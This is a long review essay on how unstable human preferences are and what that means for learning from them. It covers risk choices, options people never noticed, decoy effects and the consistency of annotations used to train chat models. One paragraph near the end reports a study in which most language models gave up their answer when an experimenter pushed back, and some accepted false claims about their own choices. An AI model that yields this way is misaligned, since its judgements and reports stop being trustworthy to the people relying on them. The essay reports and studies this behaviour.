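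The noisier the person's thinking, the smaller $\lambda$ is. Someone who cares only about average winnings, starts from half the prize and has a $\lambda$ of 0.6 should value a 10% chance of $20 at $2, but on average they will say $5.20. They should value a 90% chance of $20 at $18, but on average they will say $14.80. They seem to like risk in the first case and dislike it in the second, although they are indifferent to it.

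The more doubt people reported, the less their answers responded to the actual probabilities, and when they reported no doubt, the typical answer showed almost no distortion. People without doubts might differ in other ways, such as being better at arithmetic, so Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or splitting lotteries into several stages. People became less certain, and the distortion grew. This is good evidence that some of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of the problem, since a harder problem gives people no reason to like risk more or less.

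In a follow-up that Enke and Graeber cite, Oprea (2022) removed the risk. The equivalent of a 10% chance of $20 would be a certain payment of a tenth of $20, described so that people have to work out that it comes to $2. People still overvalued the small fractions and undervalued the large ones, and this pattern was associated with cognitive uncertainty. Fear of risk can't explain the result if people understood that the payment was certain. Anyone who still thought they were pricing a lottery would give the same answers.

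Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, extended the idea to choices about waiting. They found that people who are unsure of their decision treat different delays as partly alike. Someone who barely distinguishes a month from a year will want a lot of money to wait a month and so look more impatient than they are.

We can't tell from the measure why people are unsure. Enke and Graeber say that people may misperceive the problem, struggle to combine the payoffs with the probabilities, or not know their own preferences. People are also asked how close they are to what they "actually value", on the assumption that there is such an amount. A person who had no definite value for the lottery could also say they were 70% certain.

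### How much instability this explains

Limited computation explains much of the random inconsistency in choices between close options, because even slight noise can reverse such a choice. It may also help explain why Frey and colleagues' behavioural tests of risk-taking agreed so poorly. If the same confusion makes people look bold when the chances are small and cautious when they are large, the more confused people could look the boldest in one task and the most cautious in another, and the two tasks would rank the same people in opposite orders.

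Preference reversals are harder to explain. Suppose someone pricing the two bets from the 1971 experiment moves every probability two fifths of the way towards 50%, as in the lottery example. The long shot's 33% chance of winning becomes about 40%, and the safe bet's 99% becomes about 79%. Counting the losses, they would price the long shot at $5.16 and the safe bet at $2.97, instead of just under $4 each. This fits the way people tend to overprice long shots. But the same distortion would lead them to choose the long shot too, and the students who reversed had mostly chosen the safe bet. The explanation works only if people distort the chances less when choosing than when pricing. That's plausible, because people can choose between two bets without working out a sum, but it would need separate evidence.

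The model could also explain why irrelevant numbers affect prices, if it treated the last two digits of a Social Security number as the starting point. But with a $\lambda$ of 0.6, two fifths of the price would then come from those digits, which is very close to what psychologists mean by a constructed preference. Enke and Graeber offer no theory of what sets the starting point.

Limited computation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because helping people with the problem doesn't always make their answers agree. Some students changed an answer after a little persuasion from Lichtenstein and Slovic, but others refused to. Some of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants still couldn't rank certain gambles when they knew the exact probabilities. A calculator wouldn't help the woman with the two job offers either, because she already knows the salaries.

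## What does a choice show if the person never considered the alternatives?

The woman with two job offers at least knows about both jobs. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but she never notices it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

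Both packs belong to her choice set, which is everything she could have bought. Her consideration set, marketing researchers' term for the options a person notices and weighs, contains only the pack she bought. Her purchase can't show that she prefers that pack to one she never saw.

Suppose a learner thinks a shopper is equally likely to prefer flashy packaging or value for money. In either case, the pack she prefers has a reward of 2, the other has a reward of 0, and she follows the Boltzmann choice model with $\beta = 1$. When she sees both packs, she buys the flashy one with probability $\frac{\exp(2)}{\exp(2)+1} \approx 0.88$ if she prefers packaging and 0.12 if she prefers value. When she sees only the flashy pack, she buys it whichever she prefers.

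| What the learner assumes | Chance of this purchase if she likes packaging | Chance if she likes value | Resulting probability that she likes packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw both packs | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% |
| She saw only the flashy pack | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 70% chance that she saw only the flashy pack | 0.96 | 0.74 | 57% |

More purchases don't necessarily help. If she has a separate 70% chance of missing the dull pack on each trip, ten flashy packs in a row raise the unsure learner's probability that she likes flashy packaging to 94%. But if there is a 70% chance that she never looks at that shelf, the same ten purchases leave that probability at 53%, which is lower than after one. Even someone who likes flashy packaging would probably have bought the dull pack at least once in ten trips if she knew it was there, so the unbroken run suggests that she doesn't. A single dull pack would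 be much more informative because she must have seen it to buy it. The probability that she likes value would rise to 88%.

These figures assume that bargain hunters overlook the dull pack as often as everyone else. If they miss it only 40% of the time, one flashy purchase moves the learner's estimate to 67% instead of 57%. The learner can therefore use what people notice as evidence of what they like, but only if it has an accurate model of how the two are connected.

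### Five ways to get the options wrong

A learner can leave out options that the person had, include options that she didn't have, or do both. Freedman and colleagues also ask whether the person had the best option across both sets. That makes six combinations, but one is impossible because if the learner only left options out, the person had every option in either set, including the best one. They ignore cases where the person picks something outside the learner's set, because the learner could then detect its mistake and fall back on a safe behaviour.

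They tested the other five with simulated people and robots on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. The robot was given the value the person placed on reaching the far corner (2 points), but not how she felt about lava or about taking longer. The person showed the robot the best route in the set she was choosing from. The robot inferred a reward function from that route twice, once using her real set and once using a wrong one, and planned its own route each time. Regret is the number of points the robot lost by using the wrong set.

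| Options the learner assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for all five, so the robot usually planned an equally good route despite the mistake. Negative regret means the robot did better with the wrong set, which can occur when the mistake happens to push its estimate towards the truth.

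When the best option was available to the person, assuming she had fewer options than she did and assuming she had more had exactly opposite effects. She demonstrates the same route in both cases, so swapping the real set of options with the assumed set turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that if each mistake is as likely as its reverse, the average regret is zero. But a shopping assistant that works from a list of the shop's stock will nearly always assume that people noticed more products than they did, so its mistakes won't cancel out.

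The worst results came when the robot's set of options left out some of the person's options and included others she didn't have, and the best option wasn't available to her. In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and showed the robot the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set didn't contain her other route, but it did contain several that were shorter and had less lava. Her choice looked to the robot like the worst route available, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long walks, when in fact she disliked both. Such mistakes were rare but led to large losses. The worst of the 24 cases of this kind lost about 25 points and accounts for half of the average in the table.

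The same reversal can happen with the peanut shopper, even though the learner's only mistake is to assume she had more options than she did. Freedman and colleagues note that if a person had at least two options, a learner making this mistake will still have at least one worse option to compare with the person's choice. But the shopper had only one option. If she cares about value, the pack she bought was the worst in the learner's set, and the learner wrongly concludes that she doesn't care about value.

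Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets of routes are not a realistic model of what people overlook. They also tried a more natural bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" sounds like the place to stop. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot wrongly treated that route as one the person had considered and rejected, and it lost 0.67 points from this mistake alone.

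### Assuming too much or too little

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large set of assumed options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. Their example is an inexperienced user who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee by steering it with a joystick. The best she can do is spill three quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes she could have made any movement will infer that she wanted to spill it, since she passed up so many ways of keeping the cup upright.

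They prove that if a person always picks the best movement she can make, a robot that overestimates her abilities can become certain of the wrong reward function, whereas one that underestimates them can at worst learn nothing. That worst case occurs because, if the robot thinks she had only one possible movement, that movement fits every reward function equally well. They would rather have the robot risk underestimating her.

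The robot still needs some alternatives to compare with what she did. It can't rely on her to demonstrate them all, because people who are teaching a robot seldom show it bad movements. If she can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and chooses by the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 5$, the chance that she will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates alternatives by adding small random errors to her movements, or by working out what would have happened if she had used the joystick less or changed direction less often. Most of these alternatives would spill more coffee than she did, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

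Ten students tried the method on three tasks, and it estimated their goals better than two older methods. But the experimenters had made it impossible for the students to show what they wanted, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved across the table. A method that assumes people can do anything was bound to do badly. The new method also assumes that people are better at the task than a clumsier version of themselves, so its estimate would be wrong for someone who wanted to pour out some of the coffee.

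The two recommendations conflict less than they seem. In the lava example, the robot needed to know about the worse route that the person had turned down. In the coffee example, the robot erred by including better movements that the person couldn't make. A sensible learner would include plenty of worse options that the person could easily have chosen, and be slow to assume that she had better ones. But it needs some idea of which options are worse, which is part of what it is trying to learn. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could check its assumptions by asking. An assistant could hold up the dull pack and ask whether she saw it, which would avoid much of the problem.

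### Recovering preferences from limited attention

Economists face the same difficulty with sales records. If a person might have overlooked everything except what she bought, any purchase fits any preference. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows that choices can still reveal something about her preferences if we assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. For example, this is true of someone who reads only the first page of search results, because removing a result from the second page doesn't change what she sees.

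Suppose a shopper buys peanuts, but buys something else once the crisps have sold out. She must have noticed the crisps, or their absence would not have changed her choice. So she considered the crisps when she bought the peanuts, and she prefers the peanuts.

Repeating this step can uncover preferences that a customer's purchases seem to contradict. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a customer likes chocolate best, then popcorn, then peanuts, then crisps, but visits only the first of a shop's two aisles. Each aisle has room for two products. The shop puts crisps and peanuts in the first aisle whenever it has them. Popcorn goes there only when the crisps have sold out, and chocolate only if there is still space.

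| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| All four products | Crisps, peanuts | Peanuts |
| Everything except crisps | Peanuts, popcorn | Popcorn |
| Popcorn and chocolate | Popcorn, chocolate | Chocolate |

An observer who knows only the stock and her purchases can work out most of her ranking. She switches from peanuts to popcorn when the crisps sell out, so she prefers peanuts to crisps. She switches from popcorn to chocolate when the peanuts also sell out, so she prefers popcorn to peanuts. By transitivity, she prefers popcorn to crisps. Yet she never buys popcorn while the shop has crisps, and she buys crisps when those are the only two options. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious rule for judging what is good for people from their choices, without a theory of how they choose. In this case the rule wrongly ranks crisps as better for her than popcorn.

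The method uses only switches like these as evidence, so perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about a customer's preferences. She may be picking her favourite from the whole shop, or she may notice only the thing she buys. Consistent choices are therefore the least informative under this model, although economists usually treat them as the best evidence of a preference. The assumption about attention can also fail, for example when removing unnoticed products from a crowded shelf makes the remaining ones easier to see.

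Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, recover more by looking at how often a person chooses each option. In their model, she notices option $a$ with a fixed probability $\gamma(a)$, whatever else is available, and picks the best of the options she notices. She therefore picks $a$ when she notices it and misses everything better:

$$P(a) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \text{ better than } a} (1 - \gamma(b))$$

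Suppose the peanut shopper prefers the cheap pack but notices it on only 30% of her trips, while she notices the flashy pack on 90%. She buys the cheap pack 30% of the time, the flashy one 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time, and nothing on the remaining 7% of trips. A learner that used the Boltzmann model and assumed she always saw both packs would conclude that she prefers the flashy one, because she buys it about twice as often.

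Taking each pack off the shelf in turn would correct this. Without the flashy pack, she still buys the cheap one 30% of the time, because she was already buying it whenever she noticed it. Without the cheap pack, her purchases of the flashy one rise from 63% to 90%. Only the preferred pack takes sales from the other. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if an observer knows how often she chooses each option from every possible set of options, exactly one ranking and one set of probabilities of noticing each option will fit her choices.

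That is a lot of data, since thirty goods allow over a billion possible selections, and the observer also has to know how often she buys nothing. The result also depends on attention staying the same from one selection to the next. If attention to each product can depend in any way on what else is on the shelf, the model fits every possible record and the observer learns nothing from it.

Economists are still looking for less demanding methods. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) warns that if people are asked what they considered, the options they list probably just reflect what they like. It instead proposes treating everything a person has chosen before as her consideration set, and proves that this gives accurate estimates in the long run if she follows the Boltzmann model with the same probabilities each time. A shopper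 who had only ever bought flashy peanuts would have just that option in her set, so a learner would infer nothing when she bought them again. The method also discards some useful evidence, because it ignores any option she considered every week but always rejected.

Another approach uses prices. If everyone considers every product, the effect of product A's price on demand for product B should equal the effect of B's price on demand for A. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), discussed in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026), use departures from this symmetry to detect that prices are affecting what people notice. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* tries to estimate how much consumers gain or lose from a change without separating what they like from what they notice. That could be enough for a government deciding on a tax, but not for an assistant that can show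 the shopper both packs and has to recommend one.

### When a recommender picks the options

A learner that knows exactly which options each person saw can still draw the wrong conclusions from their choices if someone selected those options to suit the person. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. A quarter are cat people, who pick a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who pick a dog 75% of the time. Nobody wants a fish. Three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while the other quarter also see a fish. Among dog people, a quarter see only a cat and a dog, and three quarters also see a fish.

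If everybody saw the same pets, 62.5% would pick a dog, whether or not the pets included a fish. But the people who see only a cat and a dog are half cat people and half dog people, so 50% of them pick a dog. Of the people who also see a fish, 90% are dog people, so 70% of the group picks a dog. A learner without data on who is a cat person and who is a dog person will infer that adding a fish makes dogs more attractive.

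If the learner does know who is who, it can correct the mistake by dividing each choice's weight by the probability that the person would see those options. Among the people who saw only a cat and a dog, each cat person had a 3/4 chance of seeing that pair and counts as 4/3 of a person, while each dog person had a 1/4 chance and counts as 4 people. The weighted share who pick a dog is then 62.5%, which is the correct figure.

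Tomlinson and colleagues applied this correction to hotel bookings on Expedia. The uncorrected models implied that travellers cared a great deal about price, but the corrected models gave it much less weight. This makes sense if Expedia was already showing people hotels in the right place and of the right standard, leaving mainly price to compare. An assistant that learned from the raw bookings might send someone to a cheap hotel miles from where they wanted to stay. But Tomlinson and colleagues couldn't check the corrected model directly, because they had no record of what travellers would have booked from a random list. The correction also works only if the learner has the information the recommender used, and if every kind of traveller had some chance of seeing every list.

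Researchers sometimes cause this problem by guessing which options people had. Two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops had become standard tests for theories in which the available options change people's preferences. The options listed for each person were partly guesswork. They included walking if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the person had a licence and the household had a car. When Tomlinson and colleagues accounted for people's characteristics, the apparent effects of the available options were no longer statistically significant.

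They also prove that this kind of selection can produce any pattern of choices, even if every person has steady preferences. Without information about the choosers, we can't tell from a log whether an extra option changed what people wanted or was just offered to people who already wanted something different.

### The decoy effect

Experimenters can settle that question by randomly choosing who sees the extra option, and they have found cases where seeing it does change people's choices. Suppose one flat is ten minutes from work and costs £1,000 a month, and another is forty minutes away and costs £700. A letting agent adds a third, fifteen minutes away for £1,100. Nobody should want the third flat, because the first is both closer and cheaper. But adding it tends to make people choose the first flat more often. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, or the attraction effect. The Boltzmann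 model cannot produce this effect, because in that model a new option can only make the others less likely to be chosen.

Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that the tenant prefers the first flat all along but considers it only when the decoy draws her attention to it. In that case, her choice with the decoy present is the better guide to what she wants. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) offers a different explanation, that people choose by how the options rank on each attribute. The decoy moves the first flat from last to second on price and the second flat from second to last on distance. If so, the decoy has changed how the two flats compare, and neither choice is a better guide to what she wants.

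*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the effect's mixed replication record. Researchers have reported it in people, monkeys, honeybees and slime moulds. But in 2014, two teams found that it mostly vanished when they replaced numbers with pictures or descriptions. For example, adding a mouldy apple didn't make people more likely to choose a good apple over an orange. A 2021 study found no effect when people chose between films by title. Other teams have since produced it with bar charts and shapes, and one found no sign of it even with numbers.

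Hasan and colleagues ran a new experiment on choices between flats as a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They found a robust decoy effect overall. Its strength depended on the order of the flats on the screen and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on whether the layout made it easier to compare the flats feature by feature. Order also mattered in an earlier set of experiments where people judged shapes. The effect reversed when the competing option sat between the decoy and the option the decoy was meant to help.

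Lotteries may be another exception. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found no decoy effect in choices between them, although nearly everyone avoided the decoy, which suggests they could see it was inferior. So the decoy effect is real, but a learner can't apply one standard correction for it. The learner would need to know which other options were on the screen and how they were arranged.

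## How stable are the judgments used to train language models?

Most of the experiments so far asked people about bets, headsets, flats or photographs. Rating answers for a chat assistant is a different job, and raters' judgments could be more or less stable. Developers can seldom check because, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice in the most widely used datasets.

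### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

One study of moral choices did repeat its questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. People made 60 choices in each session, and sessions were about two days apart. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features each time so that people would not recognize the pairs.

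In two of the six pairs, nearly everything favoured one patient. In others, the advantages were more evenly split. For example, one patient had waited nine years, could work 40 hours a week after the operation and had no convictions for violent crime. The other had waited seven years, could work 30 hours and had two convictions, but had four dependent children instead of two and would gain 15 years of life instead of 10.

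For each pair of patients, Keswani and colleagues identified which one a person usually chose and counted how often that person chose the other. On average, people did so in 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair, and least often for the lopsided pairs.

The upper figure, 20%, reflects more inconsistency than it appears to. Someone who gives their less common answer 20% of the time will contradict themselves in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of comparisons between two answers to the same question. Someone who answered by tossing a coin six to ten times would score only 34% to 38%, because one patient usually gets more of the tosses by chance. A score of 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin-tossing.

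Keswani and colleagues also used each person's answers to the other pairs to estimate how close the six repeated choices were for that person. People were less stable on close choices, and tended to be less stable if they considered many features or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it depends on how hard people find the choice.

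But random noise would produce the same pattern, because it reverses close choices more often than clear ones. The pattern would also fit people having no ranking of the options, since someone who can't weigh two extra children against two more years of waiting might go by whichever came to mind. Preferences constructed during the task could produce it too, if people favoured whichever feature was at the top of the screen. The order of the features was random, so the same data could test for this effect.

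Some evidence suggests that people really changed how they chose. For each person, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12), which random error alone would not explain. The most stable people came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about or grown tired of reading eight features per patient. An AI system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone don't show which one occurred.

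Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were below the median on both measures of stability than for the 147 who were above it on both. Much of that difference is unavoidable, because random answers can't be predicted. But in three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training, which suggests that some of their preferences were drifting.

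### Conflicting ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. People scored chatbot responses for PRISM, while 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100, for PluriHarms. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the second dataset, reports that its annotators were all based in the United States and rated requests in English, not a model's answers to them.

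Ghafouri and colleagues counted a conflict whenever one person's scores for two similar items were at least 15 points apart. They found conflicts in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms.

Both figures include many reasonable differences. In 70 of PRISM's 136 conflicts, the person was scoring different responses to the same prompt, and a good response deserves more points than a bad one. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs the two prompts were not equivalent. In one of these, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. The researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful. Their detailed results imply that about 106 of the 240 conflicts were in the direction they expected.

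The researcher who classified the prompts judged that the other three pairs made the same request in different words. For these pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

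| Request | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding reactor controls | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Finding an app's security flaws | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Ghafouri and colleagues take the large differences as evidence that people construct their ratings from the wording. The averages support this only for the reactor. Individual ratings of the security prompts differed by almost as much, but the differences cancelled out in the average, as they would if people answered with random error or if the wording pushed different people in opposite directions. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we don't know how much the ratings would have differed with the same wording.

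### Four categories for 44 cases

PRISM contains some exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four categories, each with its own remedy.

| Category | Example | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) | Exclude or give less weight |
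| Constructed preference: formed from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: a slip or confusion about the task | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | Use for training |

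The 57% is a share of only those cases that the researchers selected because the scores conflicted. They acknowledge that it can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings overall.

The classification also depends heavily on what people were rating. If Ghafouri and colleagues could not think of a plausible preference about an exchange, they usually treated a large change in its score as a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks in that category, along with seven of the eight about facts, but none of the 18 about opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern largely results from their use of content type to assign the categories, though they see it as a sign that the categories are meaningful.

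The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might be quite sure that it was fine but have no idea what number "fine" should get. They might still prefer it to an insult every time. They would then be like the students who reliably valued a keyboard above a trackball but whose prices depended on their Social Security numbers. PRISM's scores also come from longer conversations, so someone might give "You're welcome" 100 after useful advice and 50 after a disappointing chat.

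### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most serious claim is that inconsistency biases the data. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Leaving out the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This analysis defines consistency differently. The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they then calculated an inconsistency ratio:

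$$\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random samples of their ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. But the prompts within a theme all differ, so an annotator who notices real differences between them will also have a higher ratio.

The scale's upper limit could add to the problem. Suppose two annotators agree on how ten prompts compare. Five are dangerous, with severities of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five are milder, with severities from 0 to 40. A strict annotator adds 30 points to each severity and a lenient one subtracts 20, but ratings must stay between 0 and 100. For the dangerous prompts, the strict annotator gives one 90 and four 100s, while the lenient one gives 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Their inconsistency ratios are about 0.03 and 0.26. The lenient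 annotator therefore looks about ten times less consistent, even though both would give the same ratings if asked again.

The bottom of the scale has the opposite effect on the milder prompts, so a ceiling could help explain the result only if the themes contain more prompts near the top of the scale than near the bottom. That is plausible for a list of harms. To test whether a ceiling contributes, researchers could have people rate the same prompts twice, leaving out those near either end of the scale, and check whether the people who change their answers most are more lenient.

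Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

Small panels are also volatile. If 55% of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will disagree with them about 41% of the time. Filtering annotators clearly changes some labels, but this may just be because the two halves of annotators have different standards. *PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to individual annotators were more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which would be hard to achieve if people's disagreements were mostly random.

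### Explaining a choice they did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to the comparisons used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. Four times per person, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them why they chose it. People explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so Wu counts 91% as undetected.

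Nine participants noticed the swap without objecting during the task, and described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The reasons people gave also suggest that many remembered something about their original choice.

| What the written reasons matched | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the person had originally chosen | 69 |
| The rejected response on the screen | 42 |
| Neither, because the reasons were too vague | 71 |
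| The person objected to the swap | 18 |

Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu checked the results. Of the reasons that matched one of the two responses, 62% matched the one no longer on the screen.

More importantly, the swap came after the choice, so people who missed it may still have had a real preference, as with the photographs. In ordinary annotation, the original choice is saved and nobody swaps it, so the 91% is not an error rate for training data. Wu would have to show people the same pairs again to find out whether their choices were stable, and lists this as future work. The experiment is stronger evidence against using written reasons to check ratings, because people's explanations of undetected swaps were about as long as their explanations of choices that weren't swapped, and took as much time to write.

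Replacing people with language models may not make the judgments more stable. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had picked the response they had actually rejected. Nine nearly always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But when the experimenter disagreed with a model's choice and asked it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. The models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 4, and newer ones may behave differently.

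### Deliberately wrong labels

Wu then tested how much unreliable labels would damage a reward model, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one, and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for one with 2 billion.

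The usual accuracy test, which measures how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher, showed little of the damage. For the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If 73% of raters prefer one response to another, the gap between their scores is about 1. Randomly reversing 30% of the labels lowers that share to 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 59% and the gap to 0.37. The gap shrinks by almost two thirds, but the same response still scores higher. With enough data, random reversals hide the ranking completely only when they reach half of all labels.

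Weaker scores from a reward model can still lead to worse answers. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had reward models trained on partly reversed labels pick the best one. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less this improved the answers, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, even though the model gave them higher scores as it had more responses to choose from.

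Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Wu considers this worrying because people are probably least reliable on close pairs. But Wu reversed all of these labels, and an annotator who guessed would still get about half of them right. The test is closer to what would happen if some feature of the wording pushed everyone towards the worse answer.

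Keswani and colleagues' 6–20% can't be compared directly with Wu's 16.3% either, because the HH-RLHF labels already include any instability among the original annotators. Wu estimates that these labels contained 10–15% noise before any were deliberately reversed.

### Is this just noise?

Many AI researchers could accept these results and still see no need to change much. Statistical models can already estimate how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each item is, and combining many ratings reduces the remaining error. If each of 25 annotators independently picks the better response 73% of the time, the majority will pick it more than 99% of the time.

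Ghafouri and colleagues reply that their four categories need different remedies, which a single noise model would not provide. They accept that if someone prefers a response in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. But the same model would treat someone with no view as having a weak preference, and it could count a reaction to the wording as a reaction to the content. They also argue that the errors tend towards leniency, so they won't average out. Wu likewise argues that constructed preferences produce patterned errors, while many noise-correction methods assume that errors are independent.

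The leniency argument is weak if a ceiling explains part of the result, and the two reactor prompts are better evidence. The same 91 people rated both wordings, and the average ratings still differed by 15 points. Adding more raters would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. A richer model could adjust for the wording, but it would need data from several wordings, and someone would have to decide which wording to trust. The statistical tools may therefore be good enough while the datasets lack the repeated and reworded questions those tools need.

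Carelessness could also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and Keswani and colleagues had removed the sessions in which people failed such checks. But these checks don't rule out brief lapses by people who are usually careful.

### Repeating, rewording and reordering

Some of these checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. By their estimate, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to assess a dataset but not to judge individual annotators, because someone who is consistent 80% of the time would score 70% or less on 20 repeats about one time in five.

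Exact repeats are most useful as a baseline. Suppose annotators reverse 20% of their choices when they see the same pair again a week later. If they also reverse 20% when the question has new wording, the wording probably makes little difference. If they reverse 35%, the wording probably matters. Researchers can run the same comparison with the two responses in the opposite order.

| Test | Random error | No ranking | Constructed preference |
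|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pair exactly | Reversals, mostly on close pairs | Reversals, unless the person follows a habit | Few reversals if the cues stay the same |
| Reword the question or swap the order | No more reversals than with exact repeats | More reversals if people use the wording or order to break the deadlock | More reversals, often in a predictable direction |
| Clearly improve one response | More people choose it | Some people remain torn | Depends on whether the improvement stands out |
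| Allow "I can't say" | Little reason to use it | People use it for the same pairs each time | People may answer confidently anyway |

Rewording a question separates random error from constructed preferences fairly well, but someone who has no ranking might also answer according to the wording. An option to decline helps identify those people, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including one. To detect real changes of view, researchers need to repeat questions both within a session and weeks apart. Ghafouri and colleagues' most thorough version has annotators redo 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks. They estimate that this version costs half the original budget or more.

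Consistency checks won't detect when annotators interpret the question differently from one another. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing some annotators about how they understand the criteria.

### Does filtering improve the trained model?

Some researchers already use consistency to select or weight their data. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one "much better". *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 scenarios for each participant and gives more weight to people who repeat their answers. Both papers use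 consistency to evaluate models, so they provide little evidence about whether training on consistent people's judgments would produce better ones.

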